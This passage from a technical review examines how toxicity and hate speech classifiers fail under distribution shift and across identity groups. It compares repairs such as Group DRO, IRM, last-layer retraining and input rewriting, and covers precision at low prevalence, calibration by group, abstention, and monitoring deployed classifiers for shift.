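On the tweets, training on the edited data lowered the average of the false positive and false negative rates from 40% to about 34% for hate speech and from 40% to 35% for sexism. The classifiers missed less abuse but flagged more harmless tweets, more than twice as many for sexism. False positives probably rose because many editors changed the identity word itself. If someone makes a sexist tweet harmless by replacing "women" with "people", the model learns to treat "women" as a sign of sexism. In further tests, training on edits of this kind generally gave the highest false positive rates, and mixing them with other edits reduced the problem for hate speech.

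Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception, where both error rates fell by more than half. The model now recognised sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed words for feelings, such as "hate" and "love", and many HateCheck sentences differ from each other in the same way. Because the test resembled the training edits, the tweets are probably a better guide to performance on a website.

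### Giving some groups more weight

Instead of changing the comments, developers can change how much each one counts. If L_g is the average loss on group *g*, training minimises

$$\sum_g w_g L_g$$

In standard training, w_g is the group's share of the data. Reweighting changes it, often to the same value for every group. Sampling examples from rare groups more often during training has nearly the same effect.

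The groups can be just the two labels. About 11% of CivilComments is toxic, so giving the labels equal weight multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about 0.89/0.11, or 8. A comment that would have scored 0.11 now scores 0.50. If the original scores were accurate probabilities, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.11 would flag the same comments without retraining.

Group DRO (short for group distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is to make the highest group loss as low as possible:

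$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the usual algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and raises it faster when the group's loss is higher:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}$$

It then adjusts the model to lower Σ q_g L_g. The step size η controls how fast the weights move.

Suppose harmless comments have a loss of 0.2 and toxic ones 1.2, both weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.5. In the first step, the algorithm multiplies the weights by e^0.1 and e^0.6, then divides them by their sum, which gives 0.38 and 0.62. The model update now gives more weight to toxic comments, and their loss falls to, say, 0.9, while the loss on harmless ones rises to 0.3. The second step multiplies the weights by e^0.15 and e^0.45, which gives 0.31 and 0.69 after the same division. The weights change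 more slowly as the gap between the losses closes, and stop changing when the losses are equal. Real training uses a much smaller η and thousands of steps. It can also stall if the network memorises its training set, because then every group's loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

### Why Group DRO helped on CivilComments but not on Amazon

Koh and colleagues tried Group DRO and several alternatives on CivilComments. They grouped comments either by label alone, which gave two groups, or by label and whether the comment mentioned Black people, which gave four. They chose this identity because an earlier model had done worst on harmless comments that mentioned Black people. CORAL trains the model to make the internal features of different groups more alike, and IRM trains it to find features that predict the label equally well in every group. The figures are accuracy in percent.

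| Training method | Groups | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal weights | two labels | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | two labels | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Equal weights | labels and mention of Black people | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| CORAL | labels and mention of Black people | 88.7 | 65.6 |
| IRM | labels and mention of Black people | 88.8 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | labels and mention of Black people | 89.9 | 70.0 |

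Weighting the two labels equally accounts for 13 points of Group DRO's often-quoted 14-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 is smaller than the variation between training runs. CORAL and IRM did no better than equal label weights on the same four groups. Both sampled the groups equally, and tuning had selected the weakest available setting for their special penalties, so the sampling probably produced their gains.

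On Amazon reviews, where the groups are individual reviewers, Group DRO scored 53.3% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, against 53.8% with standard training. CORAL scored 52.9% and IRM 52.4%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference between the Amazon and CivilComments results to the kind of shift. Every group in the CivilComments test also occurs in training, so giving extra weight to a group the model handles badly can improve its results on that group. The Amazon test uses reviews by people who are not in the training set. Extra weight on a difficult reviewer in training teaches the model how that person uses stars, which needn't apply to anyone else. Some reviewers may also be difficult because their ratings don't match their words, and Group DRO would then give extra weight to noise. Balancing the labels offers no easy gain either, because the Amazon measure covers all of a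 person's reviews together, while CivilComments measures toxic and harmless comments separately.

### Features that predict equally well everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) helped little on the natural groups in CivilComments. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, gave it a more favourable test by building two training sources from the same comments. In each source, half the comments were toxic and half named a particular group. The group was named in 80% of the toxic comments in one source and 90% in the other. In the test source, it was named in only 10% of them, so a classifier that had learned to treat mention of the group as a sign of toxicity would usually be wrong.

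IRM adds a penalty to the loss R_e of each source *e*:

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \left. \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w} \right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here *f* is the model's raw score and *w* is a number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero only if scaling all scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that source. For a model that uses only the mention of the group, the ideal score is the log-odds, which is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the first source and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in the second. No single score is ideal in both, so the penalty is above zero. A feature that was right 75% of the time in both sources would have an ideal score of 1.10 in each, and a model that used only that feature, with that score, would have no penalty.

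The researchers used simple classifiers on top of a frozen language model. On the reversed test, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and they estimated that a model without the shortcut could reach 80%. IRM raised accuracy on this test from 48.2% to 58.1% for comments about Black people, from 48.6% to 57.0% for Muslims and from 55.7% to 60.5% for LGBTQ people. It didn't help for neurodiverse people, where accuracy was 63.0% without IRM and 62.5% with it. On the training mix, IRM lowered accuracy by about three to six percentage points.

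They also found that IRM relied on the length of a comment. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, so IRM had replaced one shortcut with another, though the new one is less unfair to the group. Comparing two sources can expose only the shortcuts whose strength differs between them, and length predicted toxicity about equally well in both.

### Retraining the last layer

UNMASK's repair of the CivilComments classifiers retrained only the classification layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the version that used human group labels in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tune a model in the standard way, then replace its classification layer with one trained on a small, held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They train this layer on ten random balanced selections and average the weights. A penalty on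 large weights helps remove features the new layer doesn't need.

Their experiments on images show the reasoning most clearly. A network learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. The retraining works much better with held-out examples than with the original ones, perhaps because the network already fits the original ones so well that its errors on them don't reveal the shortcut.

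On CivilComments, last-layer retraining did about as well as methods that retrain the whole network. Of the methods in the table, Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. SSA uses a small set of comments with group labels to guess the groups of the rest.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
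|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | nowhere | 92.1 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | validation set, to choose settings | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| SSA | validation set, also for training | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set, also for training | 87.2 | 70.1 |

The four repairs have worst-group accuracies within a point of each other, so their drawbacks matter more when choosing between them. Last-layer retraining takes minutes once the features are available, but it lowered average accuracy by about five points. Just Train Twice lowered it by only one point and needed no group labels for the training comments.

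A more recent method, SCER, tries to change the features themselves (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*). It averages the model's internal numbers over each combination of label and group. The difference between the averages for two groups with the same label gives a direction the classifier should ignore, such as the one from harmless comments about Christians to harmless comments about Muslims. The difference between the averages for toxic and harmless comments about the same group gives a direction it should use. SCER penalizes the classification layer for relying on the first kind of direction and rewards it for relying on the second.

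SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% on CivilComments, compared with 63.7% for standard training and 70.6% for Group DRO in the same comparison. But simple resampling, an old remedy for unequal classes, reached 73.3%. The difference of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs, so on this dataset the extra machinery had little measurable benefit. (The figures for standard training and Group DRO differ from those of the earlier studies, so comparisons are safest within a single study.)

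### Rewriting the text before classification

Developers who can't retrain a classifier, for instance because they reach it only through another company's service, can still change the text they send it. O'Brien and colleagues used Stable Beluga 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to rewrite each text four times. The classifier scored the original and the four rewrites, and for BERT they averaged the five probabilities to get the final prediction. One prompt asked for plain paraphrases, and the other included 16 training examples and asked for a rewrite in their style.

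The table compares these with ways of producing the four versions that take less computation, and with using the language model itself as the classifier. The figures are percent accuracy, and the new-source columns average the three shifted tests in BOSS.

| Treatment | Sentiment, new sources | Toxicity, new sources | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 52.1 | 53.9 | 88.5 |
| BERT, random words inserted | 51.7 | 53.1 | 89.3 |
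| BERT, text translated into German and back | 52.4 | 62.1 | 89.6 |
| BERT, paraphrases | 55.2 | 64.7 | 90.6 |
| BERT, rewrites in the style of the training data | 57.2 | 61.1 | 91.5 |
| Stable Beluga 2 as the classifier | 50.6 | 71.8 | 76.3 |

Rewriting the input to imitate the training data worked best for sentiment. For toxicity, plain paraphrases did better, and translating the text into German and back gave most of the same gain. The rewrites were not much more similar to the training data than the original text was. On a scale where 1 means the same average meaning, the similarity between film reviews from SST and the Amazon training reviews rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. Part of the benefit must therefore come from smoothing over odd wording and averaging several predictions.

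Rewriting every text is slow and expensive. When the researchers rewrote only the texts on which BERT was uncertain, they processed 57% of the sentiment texts and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained by rewriting all of them. Two rewrites per text worked nearly as well as four.

Asking the language model directly whether text from new sources was toxic worked better than having it rewrite the text for BERT. Asking directly did much worse on CivilComments, though, and accuracy is a poor guide when the tests contain such different shares of toxic text. More worryingly, rewriting helped only with harmless texts. A language model may well tone down an insult when paraphrasing it, so the classifier receives a politer comment than the one the target would read.

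### Groups that nobody listed

Most of these methods need someone to decide in advance which groups matter and to label at least some comments by group. Choosing too few groups can lower accuracy for the others. When Koh and colleagues separated out comments about Black people, accuracy on those comments improved slightly but fell for some other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. They noticed the drop because they were measuring accuracy for eight identities. CivilComments-WILDS has no separate measure for disabled people or immigrants, so worst-group accuracy can rise while classifiers get worse on comments about these groups.

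Just Train Twice partly avoids this, because it gives more weight to every mistake, whichever group the comment mentions. But some apparent mistakes are correct predictions with wrong labels, and the second model learns those wrong labels more firmly. Developers also use the listed groups to decide how much extra weight to give the mistakes. UNMASK found its patterns without group labels, but it can find only patterns that a short program can detect.

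The problem is worst when a group is missing from the training data, because there are no examples to reweight. Park and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, leaving one combination of colour and label out of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% with standard training, 16.3% with resampling, 44.1% with Group DRO and 59.6% with SCER. This is the best evidence for SCER's approach, but colour is far simpler than a social group, and the researchers did not repeat the test on text.

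Fixed word lists have similar limits. In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) gave BERT two extra inputs: whether a comment contains one of 25 identity terms, and a score for how subjective it is. They argue that abuse of a group usually expresses an opinion, while harmless mentions are more often factual, as in "men and women are segregated in mosques". The system flagged fewer harmless comments than BERT and raised F1 by up to 2.43% across four datasets. But the identity-term input doesn't help with groups missing from the list, and a hateful falsehood presented as a dry statistic would seem harmless by its subjectivity score.

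### Fewer false alarms or less missed abuse

On CivilComments, equal weighting and Group DRO mainly reduce missed abuse. Koh and colleagues' standard model caught 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions, while the one trained with Group DRO on the two labels caught 72.0%. Average accuracy fell by two points. If the model caught about 15 points more of all toxic comments, which make up 11% of the data, this gain would have raised the average by about 1.6 points. For the average to fall by two points despite that gain, the share of harmless comments flagged must have risen by roughly four points.

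After this repair, the two kinds of error were about equally common in the groups that fared worst. The model missed 31% of toxic comments about Christians and flagged 28% of harmless ones about Black people. Making it flag more or fewer comments overall would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so further improvement requires the model to get better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones.

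UNMASK's repair and input rewriting have the opposite effect and mainly improve accuracy on harmless comments. Worst-group accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can't show whether a repair has improved a classifier or merely made it stricter or more lenient. To find out, developers can set the old and new versions to flag the same share of harmless comments about a group, then count how many toxic comments about that group each one misses.

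## Scores, thresholds and human review when harmful posts are rare

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of all others. On a test set in which half the posts are hateful, 98% of its flags are correct. On a website where 700 of 100,000 posts (0.7%) are hateful, the classifier catches 560 of them and wrongly flags 1,986 of the other 99,300. Only 22% of its flags are now correct, although neither error rate has changed.

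The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. If π is the prevalence, TPR the share of hateful posts caught and FPR the false positive rate, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor, here 40, depends on the classifier, and the second depends on how common hate is on the website. On the balanced test, the second factor is 1. At a prevalence of 0.7%, it is about 0.007, so the odds that a flag is correct are 0.28. To reach 90% precision on this site while catching 80% of the hate, the classifier could flag no more than one in 1,600 harmless posts.

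Rarity also distorts estimates of how much abuse a site has. Our classifier flags 2.5% of the posts, more than three times the true share of hate. Someone who knows both error rates can correct for this:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives 0.7% again. But if a new topic raises the false positive rate to 3% and nobody notices, the same formula gives 2.0%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) addresses this problem by labelling a sample to learn how a classifier's outputs relate to the correct labels, then using that relation to estimate prevalence elsewhere. The estimate is only as accurate as the assumption about what stays the same between the two sources.

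### A random day on Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public classifiers at realistic rates of hate speech, using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from all those posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three trained raters labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4%. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

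The researchers tested popular open-source hate speech classifiers, Perspective's identity-attack score and two small general language models. They measured average precision, which is a classifier's precision averaged as its threshold is lowered and the share of hate it catches rises from 0 to 100%. The mean result was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck.

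Part of this drop occurs because average precision depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are hateful. Ranking posts at random gives an average precision equal to the prevalence, which is about 0.7% for HateDay but 69% for the English HateCheck. Prevalence also affects comparisons between countries. The table gives Perspective's average precision in percent, and the last column divides the HateDay result by the prevalence.

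| Tweets | Hateful share | Academic datasets | HateDay | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4 | 58.9 | 10.1 | 25 |
| United States | 0.5 | 58.9 | 12.3 | 25 |
| India | 1.7 | 61.9 | 42.9 | 25 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 44.1 | 8.6 | 29 |
| German | 1.0 | 53.6 | 18.8 | 19 |
| Indonesian | 0.3 | 65.5 | 11.1 | 37 |

Perspective's result is about 25 times the chance level in both India and the United States. It seems to do far better in India, but the higher prevalence of harmful posts there could account for much of the difference. This doesn't make the American result any better for a moderator, who still has to deal with the false alarms.

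Many of those false alarms were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every language and country, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest. Many of the high-scoring neutral tweets mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that may have been hateful, but the raters couldn't tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

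The classifiers most often missed hate about politics and gender. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German tweets, yet few academic datasets cover it. Tonneau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between average precision and how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those on Twitter. Average precision had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data. This suggests that collecting different kinds of examples would help more than collecting more of the same kind, but the comparison covers only twelve languages and countries, and differences in prevalence could contribute to the correlation. The results also depend on how hate speech is defined. The raters counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many definitions don't protect political groups.

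The individual results are uncertain because hateful tweets are so rare. The Kenyan sample contains only 31. The study also covers a single day on one platform, and social media companies have private models that can use a person's earlier posts and other users' reports.

### How much people would have to read

If moderators read the tweets with the highest scores, they would have to review at least 10% of each day's tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, that is 5.1 million tweets a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 5,300 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 1% would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. At the average prevalence, 140 to 280 of every 1,000 tweets a moderator read would then be hateful.

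A site with few moderators has to decide whether to send them the posts with the highest toxicity scores or those the classifier is least certain about, with scores near 0.5. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared these strategies in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, using BERT classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments and then applied to CivilComments. Between the Wikipedia comments and CivilComments, the plain BERT model's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, while its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%. The researchers counted only 2.5% of the CivilComments data as toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 97.5% accurate.

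If moderators review a share α of all comments and always decide correctly, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$\text{accuracy of the classifier} + \alpha \cdot \text{RE}$$

Review efficiency (RE) is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier misclassified. Reviewing a comment raises accuracy only if it corrects an error, so if moderators review 1% of comments and the classifier was wrong on 40% of those, accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points.

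Sending uncertain comments to moderators raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in the best cases. On Wikipedia comments, it also improved the system's AUC more than any change to the model did. But when moderators could review a large share of comments, the highest-scoring comments contained more mistakes than the most uncertain ones, because the classifiers made more false positives than false negatives. On CivilComments, where toxic comments were rarer, this happened at a smaller share. If a site lets only people delete posts, moderators may also need to see the high-scoring ones first, regardless of efficiency.

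Assuming that moderators are always right overstates the benefit of sending them uncertain comments, because some comments that are hard to classify automatically are also hard for moderators to judge. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found that people agreed least about comments that Perspective scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

### When a score of 0.8 does not mean 80%

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the comments it scores at about 0.8, about 80% should be toxic. To measure this, researchers sort comments into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that is toxic. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of comments *n_b* in each bin:

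$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{share toxic}_b - \text{average score}_b \right|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even when the scores in a small bin are far off. If 900 of 1,000 comments fall in a bin with an average score of 0.05, and 5% of them are toxic, that bin adds nothing to the ECE. If the other 100 have an average score of 0.8 but only 60% are toxic, the gap is 0.2. That bin holds a tenth of the comments, so the ECE is only 0.02.

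Calibration depends on prevalence. Suppose a site where 1% of comments are toxic uses a model that was perfectly calibrated on data where 11% were. If nothing else differs, the odds implied by each score are too high by a factor of about 12, so a comment that scores 0.80 has only about a 25% chance of being toxic. The site can correct the scores if it knows its own prevalence.

Errors that vary with a post's subject are harder to correct than consistent ones. For posts containing reclaimed slurs, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared Perspective's identity-attack scores with the share of raters who would flag each post as hate speech. The gap differed from one slur to another. For two of the three slurs, people were also less likely to flag a post if they assumed its author belonged to the group the slur targets.

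### Good calibration overall, poor calibration by group

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured calibration for comments about each of eight groups. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 CivilComments comments in three ways: with standard training, with extra weight on rare groups, and with Group DRO, which shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. Of the 20,000 test comments, 18,217 named no group.

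With standard training, the ECE was 0.013 overall and 0.010 on comments that named no group. It was higher for every identity group, and the table shows each group's difference from comments that named no group.

| Group mentioned | Test comments | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Black | 146 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
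| Christian | 474 | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Female | 566 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Male | 506 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |

The gaps for standard training and reweighting are statistically significant by Surana's test, but small groups inflate ECE. If a bin contains three comments that each have a 50% chance of being toxic, the toxic share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it will differ from 0.5 by 0.25 on average even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If 21 of the 83 comments about Jewish people were spread evenly across the middle seven of Surana's 15 bins, three to a bin, those comments alone would add nearly 0.06 to a perfectly calibrated model's ECE. Some of the standard model's apparent unfairness is probably this kind of noise. The gaps of 0.23 after reweighting are much too large for noise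 to explain, since the standard model's gaps on the same comments were about a third as big.

Group DRO removed the differences between groups by making calibration poor for all comments. Its ECE was 0.118 on comments that named no group, about twelve times the standard model's. Surana gives 0.134 for all comments together, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the separate groups, but calibration is poor by either figure.

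Both repairs improved the ranking they were meant to improve. BPSN AUC, which measures how well scores separate harmless comments about a group from toxic comments that don't mention it, rose for all eight groups. For gay and lesbian people, it rose from 0.80 to 0.92 with reweighting and to 0.90 with Group DRO. But toxic comments about a group became harder to separate from harmless comments that don't mention it. For White people, the AUC for this comparison fell from 0.95 to 0.83 with reweighting and to 0.86 with Group DRO.

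The better rankings hid a new kind of mistake. The next table gives the percentage of harmless comments that scored above 0.99.

| Group mentioned | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Muslim | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

With the standard model, a site that deletes only comments scoring above 0.99 would have deleted none of these. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 with standard training and 0.99 with reweighting. Memorisation may have caused the higher scores, because reweighting could make a comment from a rare group count 50 times as much as an average one. But the percentages for reweighting represent only about seven, five and four comments.

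Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two repairs. For a site that deletes posts automatically at a very high threshold, the standard model would have been safer than either repaired model. All the results come from one small model, and each comment counted only towards the first identity it mentioned.

Surana also tested the standard model on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, and its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.56. The labels differed as well as the text, since offensive posts in HateXplain counted as harmless unless they were hate speech.

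### Correcting scores after training

The usual cure for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores *z* by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

A *T* above 1 moves every probability towards the middle and leaves the ranking unchanged. Surana searched for the best *T* for each of the three models and got exactly 1.0 every time, so scaling changed nothing. This is surprising because the models had such different calibration errors, and the result needs repeating. But a single *T* can't correct errors that differ between groups or move a score across 0.5. Group DRO had raised the scores of most harmless comments about these groups, and subtracting a constant from the log-odds would suit that problem better.

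Setting a separate threshold for each group, such as a higher one for comments that mention Muslims, may not make error rates more equal. Surana chose thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 to bring each group's error rate closer to that of comments naming no group. With the standard model, the gap barely changed for comments mentioning White people, from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for those mentioning Muslims. Surana attributes this to a few harmless comments that scored so high that no threshold could separate them from real abuse.

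Separate thresholds may still be useful, because the experiment used them only to try to equalise total errors, which combine wrongly flagged comments with missed abuse. A site can always flag a smaller share of the harmless comments about a group by raising the threshold for that group, if it accepts that it will miss more abuse of that group. The site also needs a reliable way to tell which group a comment mentions, and a rule for comments that mention two.

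### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

Abstention means that the classifier labels only the comments on which it is confident and leaves the rest, usually for a person to review. Coverage is the share of comments it labels. In Surana's study, the standard model mislabeled 5.35% of all comments. At 70% coverage, it labeled only the comments on which it was most confident and got 0.75% of those wrong.

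Comments that named no group benefited most. At full coverage, the error rate for comments about White people was 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments naming no group, and at 70% coverage it was still 11.4 points higher. The gap almost disappeared for comments about men and women, and shrank unevenly for comments about Muslims. Abstention can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as the standard model's score of 0.91 for "His skin is white like the Clintons". That comment would have been among the last to reach a moderator.

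Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain why this can happen. They give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is half the log-odds of the predicted label. With a threshold τ, the model abstains whenever the margin lies between −τ and τ. If *F*(*m*) is the share of margins below *m*, accuracy on the remaining comments is

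$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

In an invented example, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. For a group with an average margin of 1.5, abstention raises accuracy from 93% to 99%, and the model still decides 70% of the comments. If the average is 0.2, accuracy rises only from 58% to 65%, and the model decides just 33% of the comments. If the average is −0.2, abstention lowers accuracy from 42% to 35%, because the model is wrong most often when it is confident.

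Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including CivilComments, where they grouped comments by toxicity and by whether they mentioned Christianity. Average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but accuracy on the worst-performing group rose at some coverage levels and fell at others. They also compared the model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and wrong decisions but spread its abstentions evenly over the groups. The real model was less accurate on the worst-performing group than this modest baseline.

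The two studies reached conflicting results on Group DRO. Jones and colleagues found that, with Group DRO, abstention steadily improved results for the worst group, at about the same rate as in the even-handed comparison. Surana found that the error rate rose as the model abstained more. Jones and colleagues' result is better supported because they found the same pattern on all five datasets and had only four groups to balance on CivilComments. Surana's groups were much smaller, and Surana notes that comments naming no group kept 83% of the weight in training. The failure may be due more to that training run than to Group DRO.

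### Noticing that the text has changed

A site can monitor its classifier's scores without knowing the correct labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the shares of scores below any given value:

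$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s) \right|$$

If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold that it had rarely reached on harmless text.

Leong tested an alarm on four classifiers that screen prompts sent to chatbots. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change in source and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off about 40 prompts after the change on average. The false alarm rate on unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers.

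One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including creative writing and computer code. Resetting the threshold on this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so a monitor needs to be calibrated on the traffic it will handle.

The switch from harmless to mostly harmful text was also unusually easy to notice. In a simulation with steady mixing, the monitor detected 80% of the changes only when about 20% of the prompts came from the new source. If hate on a website doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of posts, a window of 100 scores would hardly change.

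Another approach checks each text and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. The classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to which texts are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on CivilComments and set each detector to accept 95% of familiar comments as familiar. A detector based on the model's highest probability also accepted 92% of film review sentences from SST-2 and 93% of ToxiGen statements. The best of three more elaborate detectors accepted 62% of the SST-2 sentences and 84% of the ToxiGen statements.

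The researchers did much better when they used another language model to write examples of unfamiliar text, then trained the classifier with a third label for such text. The classifier accepted only 10% of the film review sentences and 13% of the ToxiGen statements, while its accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92% to between 89% and 90%. The test somewhat favours this method because the synthetic examples imitated the kind of text used in the test, whereas a website's operators can't know in advance what kind of unfamiliar text they will receive.

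Fine-tuning itself makes new sources harder to notice. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured how far a text's internal numbers *z* lie from the average μ_c of the nearest class, after adjusting for their usual spread Σ:

$$\min_c \; (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Chen and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity data from new sources, such as Wikipedia comments for a classifier trained on tweets. At the same 95% setting, a detector wrongly accepted 81% of the unfamiliar texts when it used the numbers from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and 30% when it used those from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had weakened general features such as text length, which easily separates long IMDb reviews from short SST-2 sentences. Training the classification layer before fine-tuning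 reduced the 81% to 60%. The fine-tuned numbers worked better for texts on new topics in the same style, however, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining the two sets of numbers.

### After an alarm

The score distribution can change without the classifier becoming less accurate. If a news story attracts more insults, scores will rise even if every decision is right. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls but the scores don't change. If a harmless phrase becomes a coded insult, the classifier keeps giving it the same low score, and the monitor raises no alert. Unfamiliar text doesn't always reduce accuracy much either. The CivilComments classifier in BOSS lost only two points of accuracy on one set of tweets.

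Even when accuracy has fallen, the repair depends on the cause. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide the rise in average loss into two parts:

$$\text{rise in loss} = \underbrace{\sum_x \left(P_{\text{new}}(x) - P_{\text{old}}(x)\right) L_{\text{old}}(x)}_{\text{different inputs}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x) \left(L_{\text{new}}(x) - L_{\text{old}}(x)\right)}_{\text{different labels for the same inputs}}$$

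*P*(*x*) is how common an input *x* is in the old or new data, and *L*(*x*) is the average loss on that input. If a classifier is wrong on 25% of comments that name a group and 5% of all others, its overall error rate rises from 7% to 11% when comments naming a group grow from 10% to 30% of the total. If the site then adopts a stricter rule on insults and the error rate on other comments rises to 9%, the overall rate becomes 13.8%. Of the 6.8-point increase, 4 points come from the new mix of comments and 2.8 from the new rule.

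Better training on comments that name a group would help with the first part, but the second needs new labels. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether any sizeable subgroup has lost accuracy through either cause, then look for the variables responsible. Their method works with named variables, such as the diagnoses in hospital records. To use it on comments, someone would first have to describe each comment by its topic, its dialect or the group it mentions.

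It also requires correct labels for posts from after the change, so the rarity of hateful posts is again a problem. If a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts, a site needs about 61 of them to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.7%, its moderators would have to label nearly 8,800 random posts to find that many.

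## Whether large language models avoid these failures

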